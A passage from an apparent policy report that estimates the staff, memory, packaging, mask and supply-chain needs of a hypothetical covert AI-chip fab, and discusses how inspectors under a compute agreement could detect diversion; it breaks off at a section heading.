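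The US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware, is meant to close this gap. The bill would ban sales of immersion scanners to China and the servicing of machines already in its advanced fabs. According to Tom's Hardware, it names five companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. After that, the US would impose its own through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to foreign goods that depend on American technology.

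The bill is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version on April 22, 2026, but neither chamber had held a floor vote by late July, according to TrendForce. Senators have since attached the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress aims to pass before the end of the year. In early December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed including a group of chip export bills in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

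The MATCH Act may still miss this year's package. Senator Ruben Gallego thinks it is too broad and might have to wait until next year, according to *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, December 8, 2026). The Dutch trade minister was due in Washington that week to argue against the bill. The Dutch government had already called its reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

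### If ASML's engineers left

A covert fab would get no support from ASML whatever Congress decides, so the arguments about the bill apply to it too. McGuire thinks China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without ASML. ChinaTalk cites experts who think all the machines would stop working within a year.

ChinaTalk itself doubts that Chinese fabs would stop if ASML left. ASML hires most of its service engineers locally, and companies like it often also use subcontractors. These people would still be in China, and the fabs could hire them for more money. For some specialised jobs, engineers come from the Netherlands or elsewhere, and those jobs would be harder to cover.

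Parts are a bigger problem than labour. The bill's wording is too vague to tell whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still supply lasers. ChinaTalk thinks a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might replace them, and unauthorised suppliers could provide some other parts. It is much less confident about scanners that stop working altogether, because China has no good substitute. It says losing the ASML machines might halt advanced chipmaking there for some years.

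In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese fabs were upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand components and help from engineers at other companies, well enough to sustain 7 nm production. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites this report as a reason to pass the MATCH Act. The report is also evidence that a service ban would be less effective than its supporters hope, though ASML may have been servicing the same machines at the time.

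ASML's records of older machines fit neither prediction well. ASML (2025) estimates that 33 percent of the machines it no longer services are still in use, which suggests that a scanner can keep running after its service contract ends. But the figure is an assumption that covers machines of all ages, and some owners presumably ended the contract because they no longer wanted the machine. The older machines are also simpler than an immersion scanner.

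Even ASML finds it hard to maintain a machine once the people who know it have left. Its PAS 5500 line dates from the early 1990s, and nearly all of the machines are still in use. ASML's *Strategic report* explains that keeping them running until at least 2035 has meant redesigning obsolete electronics, recovering lost documentation and reverse-engineering parts as experienced engineers retire. A Chinese company would have to do similar work on a more complex machine, without ASML's drawings or suppliers.

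@lithos_graphein thinks Chinese companies would eventually learn to service ASML's scanners themselves, and opposes the service ban for that reason. Once ASML left, the Shanghai toolmaker Aishengna could service the scanners, take them apart and study data that even the fabs using them can't see now. The author argues that this would teach China to build its own scanners. A domestic service industry would also help a covert fab, because it would train more engineers and make more spare parts, and ASML would have no record of either.

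So a ban would most likely cause a gradual decline, in which fabs lose machines one at a time when they can't replace a critical part. Neither side has published the failure rates or spare-parts stocks that would show how fast this would happen. A small covert fab would be more exposed than SMIC, because one broken scanner could remove half of its capacity or more.

### Four years without American engineers

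The October 2022 rules have already tested part of this by cutting off American servicing to SMIC South, which has China's largest 7 nm production line. McGuire reports that SMIC South kept running, added capacity and improved its yields. If American support had been indispensable, production should have collapsed long before he testified in late 2025.

This suggests that a fab's own engineers, perhaps with help from independent companies, can keep many kinds of machine working without the makers' support. KLA's inspection machines are especially good evidence, because McGuire says American and allied companies make all of the advanced ones, so SMIC could not have replaced them with Chinese models.

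The test did not include scanners, because ASML stayed. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that makes etching and deposition machines, also stayed and could replace some of the missing American support. McGuire credits these allied companies with helping the fab to expand. The rules may also have worsened SMIC's shortage of inspection and measuring machines. So the evidence shows that a large fab can survive losing some of its vendors, but not that a small one could do without all of them.

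### How many extra engineers

ASML's own figures give a rough number of service staff per machine.

| Where | Staff | Machines | Staff per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, end of 2023 | 1,600, all roles | 1,400 | 1.1 |
| Worldwide | 10,000 in customer support | 6,000 | 1.7 |

Both ratios are imprecise. The Chinese figure includes people who don't work on scanners, and both averages include simple machines that need less work than an immersion scanner. The worldwide ratio also combines figures from ASML's current web page and the staff text from about 2022. If more than 6,000 ASML machines are now in use, the true ratio is lower.

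A covert fab would need only a few scanners. Suppose each wafer needs 50 immersion exposures and a scanner averages 150 an hour, half its top speed. One scanner could then do 108,000 exposures in a 30-day month. A fab starting 1,200 wafers a month would need 60,000 exposures, which one scanner could handle, though a second would be useful in case the first broke down. A fab starting 6,100 wafers a month would need three scanners, or four with a spare.

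Four scanners at 1.1 to 1.7 people each would take five to seven people. An isolated fab would need more, because its engineers couldn't call on colleagues who specialise in one part of the machine, as ASML's can. Keeping one engineer on duty around the clock takes about five people. One or two specialists each for the laser, optics, stages, water system and software would add five to ten, bringing the total to 10 to 15. A fab with spare capacity could let a broken scanner wait until morning and would need three or four fewer people.

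The other machines would probably need more people in total, but there is no comparable ratio for them. If the fab had 100 of these machines and each took a quarter as much labour as an average ASML machine, they would need about 30 to 40 people. A line with 200 of them, about as many as Rapidus has, would need about 60 to 80.

A fab with a few scanners and no vendor support would need an estimated 40 to 100 equipment engineers beyond those a fab employs anyway. About 50 is a reasonable figure for a fab with 100 machines. The estimate depends most on the assumption that other machines need a quarter as much labour as scanners. If they needed half as much, the 100-machine fab would need about 70 to 100 extra people.

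Installing the machines would take more people for a while, as it did at Rapidus. ASML provides its own installation engineers and rents out special tools even for moving a scanner from one site to another. A state moving scanners in secret would need similar engineers and tools.

At ASML's ratios, servicing 350 immersion scanners in China would take about 400 to 600 engineers, so the covert fab's 10 to 15 scanner engineers would be 2 to 4 percent of them. ASML keeps track of its own engineers and the machines they work on, and an inspectorate could ask for those records. If a service ban sent the engineers to dozens of Chinese employers, the records would soon be out of date.

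A ban would also remove foreign companies' staff from the fabs. American officials who want to check on a machine need Chinese permission, which can take weeks or months, and Chinese security staff escort them on the visit. ASML's engineers, by contrast, are in the fabs routinely, and the company can see how many parts each customer orders. If a declared fab ordered replacement lasers much faster than its scanners could wear them out, ASML would have reason to suspect that the extras could be going to a secret fab.

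## Memory, packaging and masks: the people outside the fab

A fab whose engineers can run the process and repair the machines still makes only bare processor dies. To turn them into AI accelerators, a state also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a packaging line to join the memory to the processor dies. Before the fab can make its first die, it needs a chip design, a set of photomasks and a steady supply of very pure chemicals. Other companies usually provide these using their own staff, so a covert fab that could keep using those companies would have far fewer people to hide.

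### Why memory is difficult

HBM consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The maker etches thousands of tiny holes into each die and fills them with copper to carry data up and down the stack. Machines then grind the wafer thinner than a human hair, cut it into dies, and bond eight or more of them on top of one another.

The result is much faster than ordinary memory. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* describes a Chinese design for HBM3E, a recent generation, with a target speed of 960 gigabytes per second per stack. A fast phone memory chip reaches about 70, so matching one stack would take 14 of them. A state could put slower memory on its accelerators, but the processors would spend more time waiting for data. Patel and colleagues consider slower memory unsuitable for training leading language models with current methods.

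*China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates CXMT's yields for HBM3, the generation before HBM3E. About 35 percent of the dies made by CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, work, and 70 percent of eight-die stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25 percent. Dies can crack, warp or bond badly, so each extra layer adds another chance of failure. If all the assembly losses came from single layers, each layer would succeed 95.6 percent of the time (0.956<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.7). A twelve-die stack would then survive only 58 percent of the time, and the overall yield would fall to about 20 percent.

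### Huawei's memory shortage

Huawei at first relied on foreign memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung delivered 7 million in the month between when the United States announced export controls in December 2024 and when they took full effect. The 13 million stacks were enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, at about eight each.

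In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that China could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for all the processor dies its fabs could produce. They expected CXMT to make only about 2 million memory stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators. Domestic memory would supply only about one in twenty of the accelerators China could otherwise make.

Huawei seems to have obtained more memory than CXMT can supply. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, at least five times as many as CXMT's forecast output could support, although the newer models don't use the same memory as the 910C. Old stockpiles probably explain part of the difference, and smuggling may explain more of it. Wang and colleagues report that some companies ship partly assembled modules to China, where others remove the HBM and mount it beside Chinese processors.

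Huawei also has its own supply. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* says the Ascend 950 series is set to use proprietary memory called HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0. But Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, writes that this memory has no named source and that no Chinese maker yet produces HBM in volume. This should worry an inspectorate, because Huawei sells these accelerators openly and outsiders still haven't publicly identified the plant that makes their memory.

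CXMT's progress has been slow. It sent HBM3 samples to Huawei in 2025 and planned large-scale production for 2026, according to DigiTimes' *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. It has since made small quantities of HBM3E, which several Chinese chip designers are testing, and plans to expand production in 2027, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*.

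In Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (late October 2026), two people familiar with the plans put the yield at 20 to 30 percent, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. One of them expected limited production to begin within two months. CXMT was going ahead despite the low yield because the memory shortage was so severe. Huawei and three other Chinese companies had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs rose.

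Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM at the end of 2025. They forecast 30,000 out of 350,000 by the end of 2026. The later reports of limited production make 30,000 look optimistic.

### How many people make memory

CXMT had 7,491 research and development employees in June 2026, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Speeds up Talent Push as R&D Workforce Reportedly Surges 60% YoY* (2026). They made up 33.42 percent of its staff, so the company employed about 22,400 people. Only a small share of them can be working on HBM, since nearly all of CXMT's output is ordinary memory.

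CXMT started with 2.8 terabytes of technical documents from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, according to CXMT's leaders. Wang and colleagues think the engineers mattered more than the documents. Karl-Heinz Kuesters, one of Qimonda's senior technologists, joined as a consultant and could advise on which of the old design choices to keep. CXMT also recruited in South Korea and Taiwan. Even so, ten years after its founding it is only beginning to make HBM. A covert memory plant would have to take people from a company like CXMT, because training its own would be far too slow.

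Memory fabs have more staff than logic fabs mainly because they are so large. Hunt estimates that an advanced DRAM fab needs about 6,000 workers, twice as many as a logic fab. But CXMT had 73 employees per 1,000 monthly wafers in mid-2026, while TSMC Arizona has roughly 175. The CXMT ratio assumes it was starting about 307,000 wafers a month, halfway between Wang and colleagues' figures for the ends of 2025 and 2026. At that ratio, 6,000 people could run 82,000 wafers a month, a normal size for a memory fab, so Hunt's estimate is consistent with CXMT's staffing.

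A covert accelerator programme would need a much smaller one. The 910C has eight stacks for two processor dies, or four stacks for each 0.32 H100e. An output of 100,000 H100e a year would therefore take 1.25 million stacks. If a memory die has an area of 110 mm², about 579 fit on a wafer. With Wang and colleagues' yields, the number of good stacks per wafer is

579 × 0.35 ÷ 8 × 0.70 ≈ 18

| Yearly output | HBM stacks a year | Memory wafers per month |
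|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 125,000 | 590 |
| 100,000 H100e | 1.25 million | 5,900 |
| 500,000 H100e | 6.25 million | 29,000 |

The middle output needs about five times as many memory wafers as logic wafers. Even with SK Hynix's yield, it would need about 2,000 memory wafers a month.

Memory fabs also have a fixed staff. If it is between 350 and 1,050, the range that Arizona's figures suggested for a logic fab, then making 5,900 wafers a month would take about 800 to 1,500 people. Cutting output to 10,000 H100e would reduce this only to about 400 to 1,100. A hidden memory fab would therefore employ about a thousand people, perhaps more than the logic fab it supplied.

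A stockpile of memory would make all of them unnecessary. The 13 million foreign stacks that China obtained would have lasted ten years at a fab making 100,000 H100e a year, and Samsung's deliveries in that one month in 2024 would have lasted more than five. A year's supply would fit in a truck. A state that expected an agreement could set some stacks aside beforehand, though each one it saved would leave one fewer for its declared accelerators.

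### Packaging

A packaging plant usually joins memory to a processor by mounting both on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon with fine wiring. Tiny solder bumps connect the dies to the wiring, and one bad connection can ruin a processor along with eight good memory stacks. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates this kind of packaging for leading AI chips. Patel and colleagues name JCET and Tongfu as companies building capacity in China to stack and package CXMT's memory.

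A covert fab with an output of 100,000 H100e a year would supply about 156,000 two-die accelerators, or a modest 430 a day. If the line had 20 posts for bonding, inspection, testing and repairs that needed someone around the clock, filling them would take about a hundred people. Engineers on day shifts might add another fifty, so the line would need one or two hundred people in all. A line making a tenth as many accelerators wouldn't need many fewer.

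The state would probably have to hide the packaging workers. A civilian supplier can ship memory and chemicals to the covert fab without knowing what they are for, but a declared packaging plant would have to receive the secret processor dies and send them back as accelerators. Anyone who examined a die under a microscope could see that it was an AI processor, and inspectors could ask which declared fab had made it.

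The machines for stacking memory may become easier to obtain unnoticed. Tom's Hardware reports that three Chinese toolmakers, Naura, Maxwell and U-Preseason, are developing equipment to assemble HBM. Patel and colleagues say older bonding machines also work, but more slowly. Foreign suppliers' sales records would then be less useful for finding out who was stacking memory.

### Masks, chemicals and design

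A mask maker writes each photomask with a beam of electrons, then inspects it and repairs any flaws. A 7 nm-class process without EUV might need about 80 masks. If each took 12 hours to write, one machine could finish a set in 40 days. A small fab would wear out its masks slowly, so the state could have a set and spares made at a declared mask shop before the agreement began.

This works best for a chip that is already in production. The Tom's Hardware article *China's CXMT reportedly delays mass production of DDR5 chips to late 2025* reports that CXMT had to change the design of its DDR5, a type of ordinary memory, and make new masks because the chips had trouble at high and low temperatures. A covert fab with a new design would probably need replacement masks too. Ordering them from a declared shop would be risky because a mask set contains the whole layout of the chip. A secret mask shop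 might need 50 to 100 people.

The same choice largely decides how many designers the state must hide. If the fab copied SMIC's N+2 process closely enough, it could use the existing files for the Ascend 910B, with a few people to make small changes. A new accelerator might take several hundred designers a year or two. They could work in ordinary offices, perhaps at a company that also designs phone chips, and could leave before production began.

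Chemicals are harder to stockpile. Photoresist usually keeps for a year or less, and a fab uses nitrogen continuously. CXMT gets most of its gas from a plant that a separate company runs on CXMT's site. One of its packaging suppliers earns more than 99 percent of its revenue from CXMT. A similar cluster of suppliers would make a covert fab easy to notice.

A small fab could have its chemicals delivered instead of making them. Its 1,200 wafers a month would be about 0.4 percent of CXMT's monthly total, so even if each logic wafer used several times as much chemical as a memory wafer, the fab's purchases would be a tiny part of the country's total. The fab would need perhaps ten to thirty people to purify water and gas on site and check deliveries. Making all the chemicals in secret would take several plants and at least several hundred people, with little benefit while civilian suppliers were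 available.

### From hundreds of people to thousands

The estimates below are for 100,000 H100e a year and exclude the logic fab's staff. The memory figure has some support from CXMT and Hunt. The others rest on assumed numbers of posts, so they could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

| Input | Hidden staff if civilian plants or stockpiles help | Hidden staff if everything is secret |
|---|---|---|
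| HBM | A few | About 1,000 |
| Packaging | 100 to 200 | 100 to 200 |
| Photomasks | None | 50 to 100 |
| Chemicals and gases | 10 to 30 | Several hundred |
| Chip design | A few | Several hundred, for a year or two |
| Total | 100 to 250 | About 2,000 |

A logic fab with a few hundred people could therefore keep its headcount in the hundreds if civilian companies supplied it. Hiding the whole supply chain would take thousands of people and draw them from several small professions. A thousand memory engineers and technicians, for example, would be more than 4 percent of CXMT's staff and a larger share of the people who know how to make HBM.

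A state with a large chip industry would have good reason to divert memory from an existing plant, because that takes fewer people than making it in secret. Inspectors would then have a better chance of catching the state by checking for diverted memory at the plant that made it than by looking for thousands of missing people.

### How diversion would show up at declared plants

Inspectors at a memory plant could account for material as nuclear inspectors do. They would count the wafers going in and the stacks coming out, then check whether the yield explained the difference. The weakness is that this requires knowing the yield.

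Suppose a declared plant starts 30,000 HBM wafers a month, enough for 26 million eight-die stacks a year if nothing failed. At a yield of 25 percent, it would make 6.5 million. If it reported a yield of 20 percent, it would have 1.3 million unreported stacks, slightly more than a covert fab making 100,000 H100e a year would need. For a fab making a tenth as many, the plant would need to underreport its yield by only half a percentage point. Reuters' sources could narrow CXMT's yield only to between 20 and 30 percent, a range twice as wide as the five-point discrepancy that would supply the larger fab.

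Inspectors could do better by checking the rejected stacks. Every stack has to pass an electrical test before use, so inspectors could put their own counter on the testers, compare its total with shipments, and watch the plant destroy the rejects. A plant that claimed to have scrapped 1.3 million more stacks than it had would need to show inspectors that many broken ones. Mature production would also be easier to check, because the yield would be higher and would change less from month to month.

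HBM has few large uses besides AI accelerators, so a working HBM line would be suspicious under a complete halt. But under an agreement like Plan A, which lets the legal stock of AI chips keep growing, declared plants would make many millions of stacks, so a small diversion would be harder to detect.

Inspectors who track AI chips would also have to track loose memory stacks, starting with an inventory of those already in storage. They could use Samsung's sales to estimate how many foreign stacks reached China, but they would have no such outside record for memory a state makes at home. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include tracking chip production and only three include inspecting fabs. Without access to the memory plants, inspectors would have to rely on the plants' own yield figures.

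## The smallest workable staff, role by role

The logic fab would probably need about 450 people, in addition to the staff already estimated for memory, packaging and masks. This assumes it starts 1,200 wafers a month, enough for about 100,000 H100e a year at a defect density of 0.2. A very lean operation might need only 220 people, and an inexperienced one could need 1,000. These figures are this report's own estimates, based on assumptions about how many people each job takes. Those assumptions can be checked only roughly against the fabs already described.

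### A line of about the right size

The closest match in size is a pilot line in Albany, New York, where Rapidus's engineers trained with IBM. The non-profit NY Creates runs the line around the clock, with both immersion and EUV lithography machines. NY Creates' *Infrastructure and Capabilities* lists a capacity of more than 10,000 wafers a year through the full sequence of steps, or about 830 a month, and machines capable of developing 7 nm and 5 nm processes. According to the Rockefeller Institute's short biography *Christopher Borst*, the vice-president in charge directs more than 300 operations and engineering staff.

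So about 300 people can keep a full set of advanced machines running at low volume. That doesn't show that they could also make AI chips in quantity. The established process that NY Creates offers to customers is 65 nm, many generations behind SMIC's, and a research wafer can be useful even if few of its dies work. Engineers from partner companies also do some of the work. In one respect a covert fab might need fewer people, because it would repeat one sequence, while the Albany staff have to support many partners' experiments. NY Creates' *Accelerating Innovation* reports 856 employees in total in 2025, but that includes lawyers, programme managers and people at another site.

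The best benchmark for large fabs is the one behind Hunt's figure of 3,000 workers. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2020) assigns about 3,000 employees to a 5 nm logic fab that can process 35,000 wafers a month. That is 86 people per 1,000 monthly wafers, half of TSMC Arizona's current ratio. The benchmark's ratio is 60 for a flash memory fab and 75 for an analog chip fab.

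With one small line and one large fab, we can solve for both unknowns in the formula used for Arizona, staff = F + v × W (the fixed staff, plus v people for each thousand monthly wafers):

3,000 = F + 35 × v

300 = F + 0.83 × v

Subtracting one equation from the other gives v = 79 and F = 234, so a fab starting 1,200 wafers a month would need about 330 people. Counting all 856 NY Creates employees lowers v to 63 and raises F to 804, for a total of about 880. The choice of Albany headcount affects the estimate far more than anything about the large fab, because the staff that varies with output is only 75 to 95 people at 1,200 wafers a month.

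McKinsey's *Closing the Semiconductor Talent Gap* (2024) offers some support for the slope. It estimates that 2.9 million wafers of new American capacity will need 107,000 workers. If those are monthly wafers converted to the older 200 mm size, as industry databases often count them, the ratio is 83 workers per 1,000 monthly wafers of 300 mm. The evidence is weak because any other unit would give a very different ratio.

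### What each job needs

Another way to estimate the staff is to add up the people each job needs. In the low case, the fab copies a proven process, hires experienced people and leaves some overnight problems until morning. In the high case, many of the staff are new to the work and the process is unstable. The central case assumes a copied process, a mix of experienced and new staff, and ordinary working hours.

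| Role | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process engineers | 48 | 96 | 200 |
| Integration engineers | 15 | 40 | 100 |
| Yield and test engineers | 15 | 40 | 100 |
| Equipment engineers and technicians | 80 | 120 | 250 |
| *Engineers and technicians, rounded* | *160* | *300* | *650* |
| Operators, facilities, computing and security | 60 | 150 | 350 |
| **Total, rounded** | **220** | **450** | **1,000** |

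The process engineers cover eight types of step: lithography, etching, depositing insulators, depositing metals, heat treatment, ion implantation, polishing and cleaning. Each type has 6 engineers in the low case, 12 in the central case and 25 in the high case. A 7 nm-class process without EUV might have about 600 steps, or 75 per type, so each engineer would be responsible for about 12, 6 or 3 steps, respectively. Splitting the steps and engineers evenly simplifies the estimate. SMIC's method of printing fine lines relies heavily on etching and deposition, so those teams would be larger and the implantation team smaller.

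Six engineers per type could be enough, even though keeping one post staffed around the clock takes 4.9 people, because the fab could keep most process engineers on days, with someone on call for wafers that would spoil. At this size, there isn't much for them to do at night. Twelve hundred wafers are 48 batches of 25, and taking each batch through 600 steps means 28,800 batch-steps a month, or 40 an hour across the fab. If the control system puts 2 percent of them on hold, each type of step has two or three held batches a day. A single batch would be held 12 times on its way through. If eight of those holds happened outside the day shift and lasted eight hours each, the batch would lose less than three days out of about 90.

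About 50 of the engineers Rapidus had in Albany in May 2024 worked on production processes, which is close to the low figure of 48. But those engineers were learning a process with IBM's help, and Rapidus went on sending people, so 48 is better treated as a minimum than as the expected number.

The integration and yield numbers have the least evidence, because none of the fabs publishes a breakdown. Fifteen integration engineers would mean about four each for the transistors, the contacts to them, the fine wiring and the coarse wiring. They could run a copied sequence, but a couple of resignations could leave nobody who understands part of it. Forty engineers could compare versions of the sequence as well as monitor it. The yield team has to run the electrical tests, operate the microscopes and trace faults, so 15 is barely enough there too.

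The fab would need about 80 equipment staff in the low case and 120 in the central case. A fab cut off from its machines' makers needs an estimated 40 to 100 extra equipment engineers. The low case includes 40 of them, plus 39 people to keep eight posts staffed around the clock in a fab with about 100 machines. The starting assumption of 60 staff would have left only 20 people for those posts, enough to fill four. The central case allows for ten posts, 50 people to replace the makers' engineers, and about 20 people on day shifts. A line with 200 machines, the number Rapidus has, would need at least 25 more people.

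Technicians are easier to find than engineers. Karsten and Koslosky report that technicians and operators hold nearly half of all foundry jobs, and that 82 percent of those jobs required no more than a high school diploma in 2022. Hunt reports that fewer than 1 percent of American industrial-machinery mechanics worked in the chip industry. A fab could therefore recruit some people from other industries and train them.

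The last group in the table mostly fills round-the-clock posts. Sixty people could staff 12 of these posts, with perhaps four for moving wafers, four for power, water, gas and air, two for computers and two for guarding the site. The central case has 30 posts. These figures include the ten to thirty people who would purify water and gas on site, so adding them from the supply-chain estimate would count them twice.

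A large fab moves wafers on overhead tracks. *Semiconductor Fabs II* (2025), a LessWrong post by someone with first-hand experience of a few older fabs, describes the software that tracks every batch and chooses where it goes next, with people stepping in when something goes wrong. A small fab could use the same software and carry the wafers by hand. At five minutes a move, 40 moves an hour would keep three or four people busy, so four posts would be barely enough. Having fewer wouldn't be worth it, because batches would wait longer between steps. By the calculation in *Semiconductor Fabs II*, an extra 30 minutes at each of 300 steps adds about a week to a batch's time in the fab. With 600 steps, it would add nearly two.

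The mix of staff looks reasonable. If half the equipment staff are engineers, engineers make up 53 percent of the total in the central case. That is slightly more than the 39 to 50 percent estimated for large fabs, as one would expect for a small fab. CSIS's *Reshoring Semiconductor Manufacturing* says a fab needs hundreds of skilled workers, sometimes more than a thousand. This fits all three cases but is too vague to help us choose between them.

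The low total assumes that every line in the table is low at once, and the high total assumes that every line is high. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and a root-sum-of-squares calculation would give a range of about 330 to 720. They are not fully independent, because an inexperienced team needs more people in every role, but a total between 300 and 700 still seems much more likely than either extreme. The low case of 220 people is also below Albany's 300 and the 300 Rapidus had at its factory shortly before it started its pilot line, so there is no example of a fab this advanced running with so few people.

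### Smaller and larger fabs

A slope of 80 people per 1,000 monthly wafers fits the central total if the fixed staff is 350:

staff = 350 + 80 × W

At W = 1.2, this gives a staff of 446. Nearly four-fifths of these positions are fixed, because the fab needs most of its specialists however few wafers it makes. Variable positions equal fixed ones in number only at about 4,400 wafers a month.

Rapidus and TSMC provide the more independent tests of the formula, since the slope already comes from Albany and the consultants' benchmark.

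| Fab | Wafers per month | Staff by the formula | Reported or planned staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albany | 830 (capacity) | 420 | Over 300 in operations and engineering, 856 in all of NY Creates |
| Rapidus at the start of mass production | 6,000 (planned) | 830 | About 1,000 (target) |
| TSMC Arizona | 20,000 (estimated) | 1,950 | Over 3,500 now, about 2,000 per fab planned |
| Benchmark 5 nm fab | 35,000 | 3,150 | About 3,000 |

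The formula fits TSMC's planned staffing well but fits its present staff of 3,500 badly. That mismatch is expected if many of the 3,500 are trainers or people hired for the second fab. If they all belong to the first fab, the high case fits better. The high case assumes a fixed staff of 850 plus 130 people for every 1,000 wafers a month, which gives about 1,000 people at 1,200 wafers a month and about 3,450 at 20,000. The low case assumes a fixed staff of 150 plus 60 people for every 1,000 wafers a month, which gives about 220 people at 1,200 wafers a month.

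These three versions of the formula give the staff sizes of smaller and larger covert fabs. The numbers in brackets are the engineers and technicians in the first four groups, assuming they make up half of the variable staff.

| Wafers per month | Yearly output at D0 = 0.2 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 10,000 H100e | 160 (130) | 360 (250) | 870 (580) |
| 1,200 | 100,000 H100e | 220 (160) | 450 (300) | 1,000 (650) |
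| 6,100 | 500,000 H100e | 520 (300) | 840 (490) | 1,640 (970) |

In the central case, cutting output from 100,000 H100e a year to 10,000 reduces the staff by only about a fifth, and raising it to 500,000 less than doubles the staff. A fab making 10,000 H100e a year would need 36 people for every thousand H100e, while one making 500,000 would need fewer than two. A state that could hide 450 people might therefore prefer a larger fab, if it could also hide the machines, the electricity and the purchases.

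The figures for 120 wafers a month are probably the least reliable. No one runs an advanced processor line that small for production, and the fab would have fewer than 10,000 dies a month to learn from. Its engineers might wait a long time for enough data to tell a real improvement from luck. Some could do two jobs, which would make the low case more likely, but someone who does both polishing and cleaning is still hard to replace.

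### What a yield engineer saves

Cutting yield engineers would create work for other staff. The fab can run without them for a while, but with a higher defect density it has to process more wafers to get the same number of working chips, and that takes people too.

Cutting 20 of the central fab's 40 yield and test engineers would save as many people as it takes to process 250 wafers a month, at 80 people per 1,000 wafers. But if defect density then rose from 0.2 to just under 0.23 per cm², the fab would need 250 more wafers a month to make the same number of working full-size (665 mm²) dies, which would cancel the saving. The 20 engineers are therefore worth keeping if they prevent even that small a rise.

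A larger deterioration increases the required staff much more. Each figure below is the number of staff needed to make 100,000 H100e a year, calculated with the central formula and a fixed number of yield engineers.

| Defects per cm² | Full-size die, random defects | Full-size die, clustered defects | Half-size die, random defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 400 | 380 |
| 0.2 | 450 | 430 | 400 |
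| 0.5 | 1,070 | 590 | 470 |

With clustered defects, which are more realistic, raising the defect density from 0.2 to 0.5 adds about 160 people and triples the number of wafers to about 3,000 a month. At 50 immersion exposures per wafer, the fab would then need two scanners instead of one, not counting spares. Scanners may be a bigger obstacle than people, because only a few companies make them.

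Reducing the defect density below 0.2 helps less. Halving it to 0.1 saves about 50 people if defects are random and 30 if they are clustered, so a state trying to minimise its headcount wouldn't hire another hundred yield engineers to get there. Even with them, it might not reach 0.1. SMIC, with many more wafers to learn from, seems to have been at about 0.24 after more than three years. At 0.24, the central fab would need 1,600 wafers a month and about 480 people.

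A fab making half-size dies has less need for a large yield team. Even with 0.5 defects per cm², it would need only about 25 more people than the central estimate, though its packaging line would have to handle twice as many dies. A chip designer can therefore save the yield engineers some work, but only if the design is ready before the fab starts and the defects don't come from a fault that ruins whole wafers.

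Hiring more yield engineers won't fix every problem. They need inspection machines to find defects, and particles in the cleanroom may require better filters or stricter cleaning. In practice, defect density is the least predictable number in the calculation, but the model treats it as something the state chooses.

### Running a process and developing one

All these totals assume somebody else has already developed the process, which can take many more people than running the line. NY Creates counts 3,000 scientists, engineers and other staff from industry, government and universities at the Albany complex, about ten for every person in the team that runs the line. Many of them work on other things, such as quantum chips, so ten to one overstates the difference for a single process. *CleanRooms*, from the French laboratory CEA-Leti, lists 600 research engineers for 11,000 m² of cleanrooms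 in Grenoble, slightly more space than Albany's main cleanroom. These engineers, too, work on many technologies, from memory to imaging chips.

SMIC's history gives a rough estimate of the work needed to develop one process generation. If the letter attributed to Liang Mong-song is right, more than 2,000 engineers developed five generations in about three years. That is about 6,000 person-years, or 1,200 per generation. A team of 300 would need four years to develop one generation if people and years were interchangeable. They are only up to a point, because adding engineers doesn't shorten the three months a wafer can take to finish.

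The estimate seems optimistic for a new company. Rapidus's headcount over time adds up to roughly 1,400 person-years by the end of 2025 and 2,600 by the end of 2026. Not all of those people were developing the process, and a 2 nm transistor is harder to make than a 7 nm-class one. But Rapidus had IBM's help and apparently still can't make usable memory cells.

A covert development programme would also need people to run the line, because experiments need working machines. Three hundred developers and a fixed staff of 350 make 650, with no allowance for mistakes. Rapidus's experience suggests planning for at least 1,000 people, and SMIC's suggests four years to a first working chip and six to a useful AI processor. A state without an advanced process would therefore need more than twice the central staff for years before it produced a working chip.

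China is in a different position because SMIC has already developed its process in declared fabs. Any state with a mature process at home could keep its developers in their declared jobs and send a smaller team to copy it. Rapidus used about 80 returning engineers to transfer and tune IBM's process. Some members of a covert fab's transfer team would stay to run the line, and the central estimate already counts them. Others could leave once the yield stabilized.

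Copying still takes experience, because much of the skill isn't written down. Experienced people sent by TSMC made up between a third and a half of its Arizona staff. With the same share, the covert fab would need 100 to 150 experienced people among its 300 engineers and technicians. The rest could be capable people from other fabs, other industries or universities, if the state allowed time to train them.

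### What automation and AI can replace

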